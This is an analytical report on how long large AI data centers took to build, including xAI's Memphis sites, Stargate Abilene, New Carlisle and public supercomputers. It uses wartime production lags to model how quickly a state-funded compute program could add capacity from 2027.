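xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Colossus 1 inside a former Electrolux appliance factory. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared on the site.

| Date | Accelerators | IT power, MW | Months since construction began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 August 2024 | 25,000 | 35 | 4 |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 | 4 |
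| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | 278 | 10 |
| 22 July 2025 | 230,000 | 340 | 15 |

xAI's own account, *Our gigafactory of compute*, gives slightly different figures. It lists 122 days to build the cluster, which outsiders had said would take 24 months, and another 92 days to double it. The same page puts the total from groundbreaking to the doubled cluster at 276 days rather than 214, because about two months passed between the first cluster's completion and the official start of the expansion.

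Both counts also start after the search for a site. A Memphis business official told WREG, a local television station, that xAI was asking in early March to be running by 1 June. Counted from early March, the first 100,000 accelerators took six months and were ready three months after the company's target date.

xAI avoided much of the usual work because the site already had so much on it. The factory had 750,000 square feet of floor space and had closed only in late 2023. It had large water and gas mains and a small substation next door. The state of Tennessee had helped pay for the building with a $97 million grant in 2010, so public money contributed to this private project fourteen years before it began.

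The grid connection was the only major part not ready when xAI started the cluster. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts* describes a plan to raise the old substation to 50 MW, little more than a third of what the first 100,000 accelerators could draw. xAI brought in generators and Tesla batteries to cover the rest. TVA's board approved 150 MW on 7 November 2024, according to Local Memphis' *TVA board votes to approve needed power for xAI facility in Memphis*, two months after the cluster started running. Fortune's *xAI could have power problems in Memphis* (2025) reported that the utility was still working on that request in January. xAI was receiving the full 150 MW by 5 May 2025, and MLGW expected to supply another 150 MW by the end of the year.

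So the four-month figure is a good measure of how fast a company can fill an existing building with working accelerators, but a poor measure of how fast it can get a site running on permanent power. The lag to the first 150 MW from the grid was up to 12 months. The site's capacity also fell by about a fifth in the autumn of 2025, during a change of cooling equipment, and recovered in November.

### Stargate in Abilene

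OpenAI's first Stargate site is closer to an ordinary new build. Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle owns the accelerators and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives these dates for the campus's eight buildings.

| Event | Date | IT power, MW | Months since land clearing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land clearing begins | 31 May 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| First building fully operational | September 2025 | 103 | 16 |
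| Second building | December 2025 | 206 | 19 |
| Six buildings delivered | By 10 September 2026 | 618 | 27 |
| All eight buildings (estimate) | November 2026 | 824 | 29 |

The first building took 16 months and the whole site about 29, close to the wartime averages of 18 and 31 months for a new aircraft assembly plant. The 29-month figure is uncertain because Oracle confirmed six buildings on an earnings call but gave no date for the other two, so Epoch AI extrapolated from how long an earlier building had taken.

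Abilene is also the private case with the best evidence for a funding date. In October 2024, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2024) announced that it had represented Crusoe in a multibillion-dollar deal for the first two buildings. The first building took 11 months from that announcement. This figure is shorter because land clearing had started more than four months before the deal. Another $15 billion joint venture, described by the law firm Husch Blackwell, paid for the campus's growth to eight buildings.

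Abilene had no building to reuse, but it had a 200 MW substation, dating from 2022, that could supply both of the first two buildings. Work on power, the slowest input, had therefore started at least two years before Crusoe cleared the land. The later buildings needed an on-site gas plant and a new 1 GW substation, which still looked unfinished in January 2026.

Those later buildings also fell behind schedule. Crusoe (2025) expected the first two buildings to have power in the first half of 2025 and the other six to be complete in mid-2026. Permits date the third and fourth buildings to March 2026, twelve months after their construction began. Epoch AI thinks they were operating by late May, but Cleanview reports that they were still offline in June. Problems with power and cooling equipment also took the campus offline for days at a time during its first winter.

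The crews had already built two nearly identical buildings, so inexperience is an unlikely reason for the delay. Power supply is a plausible reason, because the first two buildings could run on a finished substation and the others could not, but the sources don't establish the cause.

### New Carlisle and Colossus 2

Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, was built on former farmland and draws its power from the grid. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 2024 and the first seven buildings, with 398 MW, to June 2025. The June date is an estimate based on how long the roofs had been finished. The head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed in October 2025 that about 500,000 chips were running, so the first part of the campus began operating 16 to 20 months after land clearing started.

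The site had 910 MW by March 2026 and an estimated 1,037 MW in eighteen buildings by October, 32 months after land clearing. Another fourteen buildings would bring it to 1,925 MW in March 2028, 49 months after land clearing.

News coverage made the project look much faster than it was. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates construction from September 2024, although land clearing began seven months earlier, and reports seven buildings running within seven months. It also describes the campus as fully operational in October 2025, when only those seven of the 30 planned buildings were working.

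xAI's second Memphis site shows what an existing building can do at a larger scale. In March 2025 the company bought a warehouse of a million square feet near a large substation and a gas power plant. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the first cluster, with 239 MW, in October 2025, eight months after land clearing next to the building. The site had 946 MW by June 2026, after less than 16 months. Epoch AI's more recent ranking gives it 1,246 MW, the most of any known AI data center. To get power quickly, xAI installed gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi.

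Even this project fell behind the most optimistic forecast. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported in the autumn of 2025 that 200 MW was running and that a gigawatt was possible three months later. The site had 490 MW in April 2026.

| Site | What already existed | Months to first working part | Months to full size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 1 | Building, small substation, gas and water mains | 4 (35 MW) | 15 (340 MW) |
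| Colossus 2 | Building, large substation and power plant nearby | 8 (239 MW) | 24 (1,531 MW, projected) |
| Abilene | 200 MW substation | 16 (103 MW) | 29 (824 MW, estimated) |
| New Carlisle | Farmland | 16 (398 MW) | 49 (1,925 MW, projected) |

The first working parts of the sites differ a lot in size, so comparing the sites at about the same capacity is fairer. The two Memphis sites passed 200 MW within 8 to 10 months. Abilene took 19 months, and New Carlisle had about twice that capacity after 16. Reusing a building and using generators for temporary power together seem to have saved six months to a year. Four sites are too few to separate the effects of the building, the generators and xAI's willingness to pay for speed.

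Reuse limits a site's size, though. Another Stargate site, at Lordstown, Ohio, can probably use the substation of an existing Foxconn factory, but its capacity will likely be no more than 300 MW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*.

### Public systems

Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, went from funding to operation faster than the other public cases. On 1 November 2023 the British government announced £225 million for it and named Hewlett Packard Enterprise as the supplier. A first phase of 168 accelerators was running by May 2024, and the full system of 5,448 opened in July 2025. It draws about 5 MW and sits in a prefabricated data center that the project had to install on the site.

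JUPITER, at the Jülich research center in Germany, took longer to procure. The European Union's supercomputing agency chose Jülich as the host in June 2022 and signed the main contract with the companies Eviden and ParTec in October 2023. A small test system with the same hardware was working by spring 2024. The full machine, with about 24,000 accelerators, opened in September 2025.

El Capitan, the US Department of Energy's supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, took the longest. The department announced the contract with the supercomputer maker Cray in August 2019, and in March 2020 it chose AMD to supply the chips. AMD did not launch the accelerator that El Capitan uses until December 2023.

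| System | Starting date | Contract | First part | Full system | Accelerators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isambard-AI | November 2023, funding announced | November 2023 (0) | May 2024 (6) | July 2025 (20) | 5,448 |
| JUPITER | June 2022, host chosen | October 2023 (16) | Spring 2024, test system (about 23) | September 2025 (39) | About 24,000 |
| El Capitan | August 2019, contract announced | August 2019 (0) | Mid-2023, installation begins (about 47) | November 2024 (63) | About 44,500 |

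The numbers in parentheses are months since the starting date. El Capitan's 63 months mostly reflect the time taken to develop a new chip, so they are a poor guide to how long a government would need if it bought accelerators already on the market. The same department tried that quicker route in October 2025, when it announced Equinox, a system of 10,000 NVIDIA accelerators at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, as a partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle. It planned to have the system working in the first half of 2026, at most eight months after the announcement.

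The European Union's AI gigafactories are much larger, with about 100,000 accelerators planned for each. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025 and had received 76 expressions of interest by June. It planned to open the formal competition at the end of the year, about ten months after the announcement. xAI took less than half that time to go from building its first road in Memphis to having 100,000 working accelerators.

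### How much of the gap is procurement?

Public systems take longer even though they are smaller, so scale can't explain the difference. JUPITER has about a quarter as many accelerators as Colossus 1 had in September 2024, and Isambard-AI has about a twentieth.

JUPITER took 39 months from the choice of its host, and Colossus 1 took 4 months from the start of construction to its first 100,000 accelerators. The 35-month gap breaks down roughly as follows.

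1. The 16 months before JUPITER's contract were procurement.
2. Abilene took 12 months longer than Colossus 1 to reach about 100 MW. If that difference is typical, reuse of a building and temporary power account for another 12 months.
3. That leaves 7 months, the difference between JUPITER's 23 months from contract to opening and Abilene's 16 from land clearing to its first building.

By this count, procurement explains a little under half of the gap and reuse about a third. The procurement share is probably too high, because xAI and Crusoe also spent time choosing sites and negotiating before anyone cleared land, and nobody outside the companies knows how much. The rest could have several causes, including the wait for a newly launched chip and a supplier's preference for larger customers.

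Isambard-AI is good evidence that the procurement delay is avoidable. The British government named the supplier on the day it announced the funding, and the system was complete 20 months later. JUPITER, which is more than four times as large, took 23 months from contract to opening. Once there is a contract, a public system in a new building therefore takes a few months longer than the first phase of a private one.

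The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 started up, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, it grows almost fivefold in sixteen months, the length of JUPITER's procurement.

### What is scarce in late 2026

The International Energy Agency said in its November 2026 outlook that delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment limit the growth of data centers, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Of these, power has the longest quoted delivery times.

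| Input | Quoted or observed time |
| --- | --- |
| Grid connection in Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years, compared with 2 before the boom |
| Combined-cycle gas turbines, the standard type for large power plants | Up to 7 years |
| Small gas turbines at Abilene | First five in place 9 months after the order, plant apparently complete after 15 |
| Purchased GPUs | About 6 months |

The figures for grid connections and combined-cycle turbines come from Cleanview. They are maximums, and a site in a less crowded region can have a much shorter wait. But Ohio's biggest utility temporarily stopped taking connection requests.

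The Abilene figures combine Cleanview's date for an order of ten turbines, December 2024, with Epoch AI's satellite images. Developers turned to these smaller turbines, which derive from jet engines, because the standard type took so long to arrive. Lead times for the smaller turbines then grew quickly too. One Stargate developer ordered more than 670 piston engines for one site in Texas, and another planned to run a 2.45-gigawatt campus on fuel cells.

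Higher prices have not brought much new turbine capacity. The three main makers of combined-cycle turbines lost money after a boom in gas plants collapsed in the early 2000s, and they told customers they would not expand much this time. They fear being left with idle factories, as American aircraft makers did in 1940.

A modern accelerator combines a processor with stacks of fast memory in one package, so a shortage of memory or packaging capacity delays the finished chip. The six-month figure for GPUs is probably too short for a large new customer in late 2026, because established buyers have already reserved much of the supply. Expanding that supply takes years. Epoch AI estimates that significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, and TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production.

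Developers can avoid waiting for a slow grid connection by paying for gas plants, but this is expensive. An empty data center building with power normally costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt, according to Cleanview. Crusoe's chief executive put the company's cost at $19.2 billion with the gas plants included. Despite the extra spending, Abilene had only about a fifth of a gigawatt of facility power in March 2026, when New Carlisle, which uses grid power, passed 1 gigawatt.

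## How soon would state-funded compute come online?

A government that funded a large compute program in January 2027 might have 3 to 6 gigawatts (GW) of new computing capacity by January 2029 and 14 to 25 GW by January 2031. Both estimates assume that deliveries climb toward 10 GW a year. If officials took six months to sign the contracts, the 2029 figure would fall by about half. The government could control several gigawatts much sooner by taking over companies' existing data centers, but this would not increase total computing capacity.

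### Which wartime lag fits which route?

A state can add compute in three ways. It can buy accelerators already in production and put them in existing buildings, it can build new data centers and fill them from the existing chip supply, or it can pay for new chip factories. The table matches each route with the most similar wartime case.

| Route | Closest wartime case | Months | Date if work starts in January 2027 |
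| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerators in existing buildings | Reopening idle ammunition plants | 7–9 | August to October 2027 |
| New data centers, existing chip supply | New aircraft assembly plants | 18 to first plane, 31 to full operation | July 2028, August 2029 |
| New chip factories | Building an ammunition industry | 37–39 to half of peak | February to April 2030 |

An empty data center already has floor space and power, much as an idle ammunition plant already had its building and machinery. Recent timelines are similar to the wartime figure. GPUs have taken about six months to arrive, and xAI filled its first Memphis building in four. But very little space is available. Scott (2026), in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, quotes Ali Asaria of the startup Transformer Lab as saying that "almost nobody has capacity available at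 any price". A government could fill perhaps a few hundred megawatts of existing space before it had to start building.

For new data centers, the aircraft assembly plant is a good match, since OpenAI's campus in Abilene took almost as long at both stages.

Chip factories are harder to compare with a wartime program. Ammunition is the closest match because its production also depended on a chain of new plants. A government that paid only for a processor factory would still need more memory, more packaging capacity and somewhere to install the chips. TSMC's first Arizona factory took about 42 months from the start of construction to volume production, slightly longer than ammunition took to reach half its peak. New chip factories are therefore unlikely to add much compute before the second half of 2030.

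Epoch AI expects lead times to lengthen with each tenfold increase in the scale of compute, so a program of several gigawatts would probably take longer to come online than estimates based on today's single sites.

### From deliveries to installed compute

Weapons output is a flow, but installed compute is a stock, so it keeps growing after deliveries peak. To find its size, add up the deliveries. If deliveries follow a logistic curve, the total after t years is

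S(t) = (K/k) ln[(1 + exp(k(t − m))) / (1 + exp(−km))]

As in the aircraft fit, K is the ceiling (here in gigawatts a year), k is the growth rate and m is the midpoint; ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives the area under the logistic curve between the funding decision and time t. It does not subtract chips that wear out.

The first case uses the curve fitted to American aircraft, with k = 1.18 a year and m = 33 months, counted from Roosevelt's call in May 1940. The calculation for two years follows.

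1. In years, m is 2.75, so k(t − m) = 1.18 × (2 − 2.75) = −0.885. The exponential of that is 0.413.
2. km = 1.18 × 2.75 = 3.245, and exp(−3.245) = 0.039.
3. The ratio inside the brackets is 1.413 / 1.039 = 1.360, and its logarithm is 0.307.
4. K/k = 10 / 1.18 = 8.47, and 8.47 × 0.307 = 2.6 GW.

The second case is an illustrative faster ramp, not based on any historical program, with k = 2.9 a year and m = 18 months. Deliveries reach 10 percent of the ceiling after 9 months, roughly the time it takes to fill an existing building, and 90 percent after 27 months, roughly the time it takes to finish a new campus. In the aircraft-like case, deliveries reach those levels after 11 and 55 months.

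| Years after the decision | Aircraft-like: deliveries, GW a year | Aircraft-like: installed, GW | Faster: deliveries, GW a year | Faster: installed, GW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 13.9 | 10.0 | 25.0 |

After one year the two programs have installed the same amount, so an observer could hardly tell from the total which path a government was on. The delivery rate would be a better clue, because it is already about 70 percent higher in the faster program. A year later the faster program has more than twice as much installed as the slower one.

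Once deliveries are close to the ceiling, the stock is roughly K × (t − m), as if the program had delivered nothing before the midpoint and run at full rate since. The two midpoints are 15 months apart, so the slower program eventually remains about 12.5 GW behind. If a forecaster can estimate only one feature of a ramp, the midpoint is the most useful one.

The aircraft-like ramp has a growth rate comparable to that of a modern industry. A k of 1.18 means that output far below the ceiling multiplies by about 3.3 each year. The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months, which is also a factor of about 3.3 a year. The match is partly a coincidence, because the data center figure describes one site at a time and includes improvements in the chips.

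### Dates for a decision in January 2027

The next table gives dates for both cases, assuming a funding decision in January 2027. It also gives the dates if contract negotiations between officials and suppliers delay the whole ramp by six months.

| Installed by January | Aircraft-like | With delay | Faster | With delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2029 | 2.6 GW | 1.4 GW | 5.7 GW | 2.3 GW |
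| 2030 | 6.9 GW | 4.4 GW | 15.0 GW | 10.1 GW |
| 2031 | 13.9 GW | 10.1 GW | 25.0 GW | 20.0 GW |

The delay removes the largest share of compute early on. In January 2029 it removes 45 percent in the aircraft-like case and 59 percent in the faster one, but by January 2031 these fall to 27 and 20 percent. The contracts therefore matter much more for estimates of 2028 or 2029 than for estimates of the 2030s, when they make little difference.

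Six months is a guess at a typical delay, between Britain's Isambard-AI, which had none, and Germany's JUPITER, which had 16 months. In the aircraft-like case, adding six months double-counts some of the delay, because the 33 months already include the 1940 contract stall.

### Could deliveries reach 10 gigawatts a year?

All of these figures are proportional to the ceiling K, so lowering it from 10 GW a year to 5 GW would halve them. Ten gigawatts a year is a very high ceiling for a government. Building that much would cost about $440 billion a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate for late 2025 of about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power.

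According to Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Epoch AI, 2025), the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year, a share equal to about $122 billion in 2025. They put NASA's spending at the peak of the Apollo program at about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion in 2025. At $44 billion per gigawatt, Apollo's share of GDP would buy about 5.5 GW a year. On that budget, the aircraft-like program would have 1.4 GW in January 2029 and 7.7 GW in January 2031. The faster program would have 3.2 GW and 13.8 GW on the same dates.

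Construction time also limits how soon compute can come online. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a planned 10 GW campus in southern Ohio (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Its developers expect construction to take six years (Shillcock, 2026, *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*). A government that relied on such projects would need six of them under way at all times to finish 10 GW a year. It could also use many smaller sites, which would spread the demand for power and construction workers over more regions.

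### The industry is already expanding

The United States had a small aircraft industry in May 1940, but the AI industry of January 2027 is already very large. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported in October 2026 that they planned to spend as much as $740 billion that year. That one-year increase of up to $330 billion is larger, as a share of GDP, than Apollo was.

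This could make the wartime lag too long. A better starting point may be the large aircraft appropriation of 30 January 1942. To apply the aircraft curve from that date to a compute program, we subtract the output that factories had already reached and scale up the rest so that additional deliveries approach 10 GW a year. The program would then have installed 6.8 GW after two years, 14.8 GW after three and 24.0 GW after four. These totals are very close to those of the faster ramp, which makes that ramp more believable as a forecast for a government that starts late.

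Aircraft output grew so quickly in 1942 and 1943 partly because the government had already paid for many of the plants, and the armed forces wanted everything the plants made. In 2027, however, the half-finished data centers will belong to companies that have their own plans for them. A government that outbids those companies for chips, turbines and electricians will get its compute sooner by delaying theirs.

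If a share d of the state's purchases displaces private purchases, the program adds only (1 − d) × S(t) to the country's total capacity. If d is one half, the faster ramp would give the state 15 GW after three years but raise the country's total by only 7.5 GW.

Displacement could easily be larger than that. Berg and Ho found that spending $244 billion a year on compute would about match NVIDIA's sales to American companies if the existing sales trend continued. They therefore assumed that the total compute for sale would follow that trend, and their project mostly changes who controls it. The U.S. Army's suppliers probably faced a similar trade-off in 1944, once their total deliveries had leveled off.

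Forecasting how large a training run a government could carry out requires knowing the state's own stock of chips, including any diverted from other buyers. The net addition to total compute matters more for the overall pace of AI progress, and it could be close to zero for the first two years.

After that, state money could add capacity, as the early British and French orders did at American aircraft plants. A government could promise to buy turbines or memory chips for ten years, which would ease manufacturers' fear of being left with idle factories. A promise made in January 2027 would have little effect on supply before 2029, because upgrading a chip factory takes about two years.

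### Chips improve and age

AI chips improve much faster than wartime bombers did. A B-24 built in 1944 did roughly the same job as one built in 1942. Berg and Ho assume that each year's chips do 40 percent more computing per watt, so a gigawatt of chips installed at the end of 2030 would do almost four times as much computing as a gigawatt installed in January 2027.

If we weight each delivery by its efficiency, the aircraft-like program would have the equivalent of about 37 GW of January 2027 chips after four years, instead of 13.9 GW. The faster program would have about 64 GW instead of 25 GW. Efficiency improvements make later deliveries count for more and slightly narrow the gap between the two programs, from a ratio of 1.8 to 1.7.

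A six-month contracting delay reduces the faster program's gigawatts in January 2031 by 20 percent, but its computing power by only about 14 percent, because the delayed program buys newer chips. But private developers can buy those chips too, so a government trying to catch up with them gains little from waiting.

Chip retirements would eventually limit the total capacity in service. Berg and Ho depreciate hardware over four years. If chips were retired at that age, a program delivering 10 GW a year would level off at 40 GW, because each year's deliveries would then only replace retiring chips. No chips would retire before January 2031, so the tables above would not change. Buildings and power connections last much longer, so replacement chips would need only the short lag of the first route.

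### Taking over compute that already exists

A government in a hurry might requisition existing sites instead of building new ones. The three largest sites described earlier, in Memphis, Abilene and New Carlisle, had a total of about 3.1 GW in late 2026. A new program would need about 26 months to install that much on the aircraft-like ramp and about 20 months on the faster one. A government could requisition the three sites in weeks or months, depending on the law and on how hard the owners resisted.

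Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American compute under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have and bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. The two estimates are consistent, since a four- to fivefold increase takes 14 to 16 months at a doubling every seven months.

Requisition can happen only once, and it would take accelerators away from companies, along with the research or services those accelerators supported. Companies that expected it might also stop building. The sites use different chips and networks, so engineers would need time to make them work together on one training run. Berg and Ho's estimate of a year's gain does not account for any of these problems.

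The legal obstacles are uncertain. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that a bill in Congress would make certain AI companies transfer half their equity to a government fund, and that a congressional report warned it could face constitutional challenges. The bill concerns company ownership, but an order to hand over data centers would probably end up in court too. In a war, or a situation treated like one, the government might get the compute first and argue about compensation later.

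Giving government orders priority, a milder form of requisition, may be more practical. The Defense Production Act lets the American government put its orders ahead of other customers', and according to Berg and Ho, federal agencies invoked it more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. Priority would get a government turbines and transformers sooner but would not increase the supply, so the gain would again come partly at the expense of private projects.

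### What published forecasts assume

The most explicit published timing for a national AI project comes from a study by Berg and Ho, which finds that an American project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That run would use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's training did, and would come about two years ahead of the existing trend.

They reach that figure in two ways. In the first, they assume that the government invests $244 billion a year for three years, that 80 percent goes to hardware, and that each year's hardware does 30 percent more computing per dollar than the previous year's. A 100-day run would then perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. In the second, they project NVIDIA's American sales and assume that the project pools nearly all the chips. It would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s (NVIDIA accelerators from 2022), enough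 for a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

They estimate that the project would need 7.4 GW of power. Twenty-seven million actual H100s would need about 34 GW for the servers alone, so the estimate depends heavily on newer chips using far less power for the same computation. They acknowledge that power plants of more than 3 GW have historically taken about five years to build. Their project avoids that wait by using some of the 8.8 GW of new gas plants already planned for 2027, or by taking electricity from existing plants near sites such as Abilene.

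A program that built everything new would take much longer. If the decision came in January 2027, the aircraft-like ramp would reach 7.4 GW in about February 2030 and the faster ramp in about March 2029. Both would have less than 0.7 GW at the end of 2027. When Berg and Ho published the end-2027 date in July 2025, it was therefore plausible only for a project that started soon and pooled compute that companies were buying anyway. A project decided on in January 2027 could meet that date only by pooling.

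Berg and Ho list other reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips just when the government most wanted them. Developers also run smaller experiments before a very large training run, and money can't speed all of these up. Their calculations leave out the effect of so much extra demand on prices. This is probably the largest omission, since higher prices would reduce what $244 billion could buy.

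*IV. The Project*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, is mainly about when the government would decide to start a program. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the mood in Washington to change "somewhere around 26/27" and the national security agencies to become heavily involved in AI development. If he is right and the program then has to build its own compute, most of that compute would arrive in 2029 or later. His timeline fits the wartime lags much better if the government takes over existing companies or works through them.

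AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, projects that each of the two or three largest AI companies will have 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. It also projects that China will pool its share, about 12 percent, in a single national effort. China's share stays roughly constant in the forecast, so the national project becomes large through pooling rather than extra construction. As compute becomes concentrated in a few companies, a government that wants to pool it has fewer owners to deal with.

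### State programs in late 2026

The programs that Western governments announced or funded in 2026 are far smaller than the worked cases, or leave the computers to private companies.

| Program | What the state provides | Planned size | Stated timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion | Up to 7 sites, at least 100,000 chips each | Operations within 18 months of contract |
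| Canadian compute pledge | Guarantees and purchase agreements | 500 MW | No date |
| US Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | 278 research projects at first | Under way |
| Ohio campus | Federal land and power | 10 GW | Six years of construction |
| US Army bases | Land at nine bases | No total | Seeking proposals |

The European gigafactories are the closest thing to a state-funded building program. The European Commission opened bidding for them on 30 July 2026, seven to ten months later than the EU's supercomputing agency had planned (EuroHPC JU, 2025). Seven sites of 100,000 chips each would draw about 1 GW if they used as much power per chip as xAI's first cluster.

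Most of the money is still uncertain. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan calls for about €30 billion, two-thirds of it from private investors, but that only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened. The terms in *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026) suggest that this €1 billion is the EU's funding for the first phase, which provides up to €100 million for each of four smaller projects and up to €200 million for each of three larger ones. Another €4 billion would follow in the second phase, and member states would match the EU's contributions. In return, the governments get time on the machines.

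The schedule has slipped again. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, and the Commission expected to choose the winners around the start of 2027. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported that the sites should be operating by mid-2028. But on 5 November, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the EU moved the deadline for the smaller projects to 4 February 2027 because member states needed more time to finish their budget procedures. If the later steps move by the same twelve weeks, those sites could open as late as October 2028, 44 months after the Commission announced the plan. That is about as long as American aircraft production took to peak.

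Canada is trying to speed up private data center construction without owning what gets built. In its November 2026 budget, the government promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 MW. The whole country has 300 MW of AI data center capacity, according to a Boston Consulting Group report that Scott cites. Data center developers prefer customers with strong credit, so the government may guarantee small companies' purchases. Sean Mullin, who helped design Canada's earlier compute strategy, told the news site BetaKit that 500 MW would be a lot today but perhaps only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. Later that month the government added C$700 million to a separate fund that helps companies pay for computing time, bringing the fund to C$1 billion, according to *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (Stan, 2026). The government can spend that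 money quickly, but only on capacity that someone else has already built.

The American government's main AI program, the Genesis Mission, is for scientific research. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments. Spending all of it on data centers would buy only about a tenth of a gigawatt of capacity. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, reports that companies have promised the program another $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Credits give researchers access to working accelerators almost immediately, without requisition or construction.

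The Ohio campus is a hundred times larger, but private companies would pay for most of it. It stands on federal land at a former uranium enrichment site. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reported that in July NVIDIA was negotiating a guarantee of about $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease the campus, and that the power project came out of a 2025 trade deal between the United States and Japan. Federal officials have promoted a $33 billion energy investment there (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*). In the spring, analysts doubted that such a large gas plant would succeed (Gearino, 2026, *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed*). Six years from August 2026 is August 2032, although the first buildings should open well before the last.

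In November the Army offered developers long leases on land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. Bidders must build a power plant as well as a data center, according to Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*. Developers can usually find land, but getting power holds up most of their projects, and the Army is leaving that to them.
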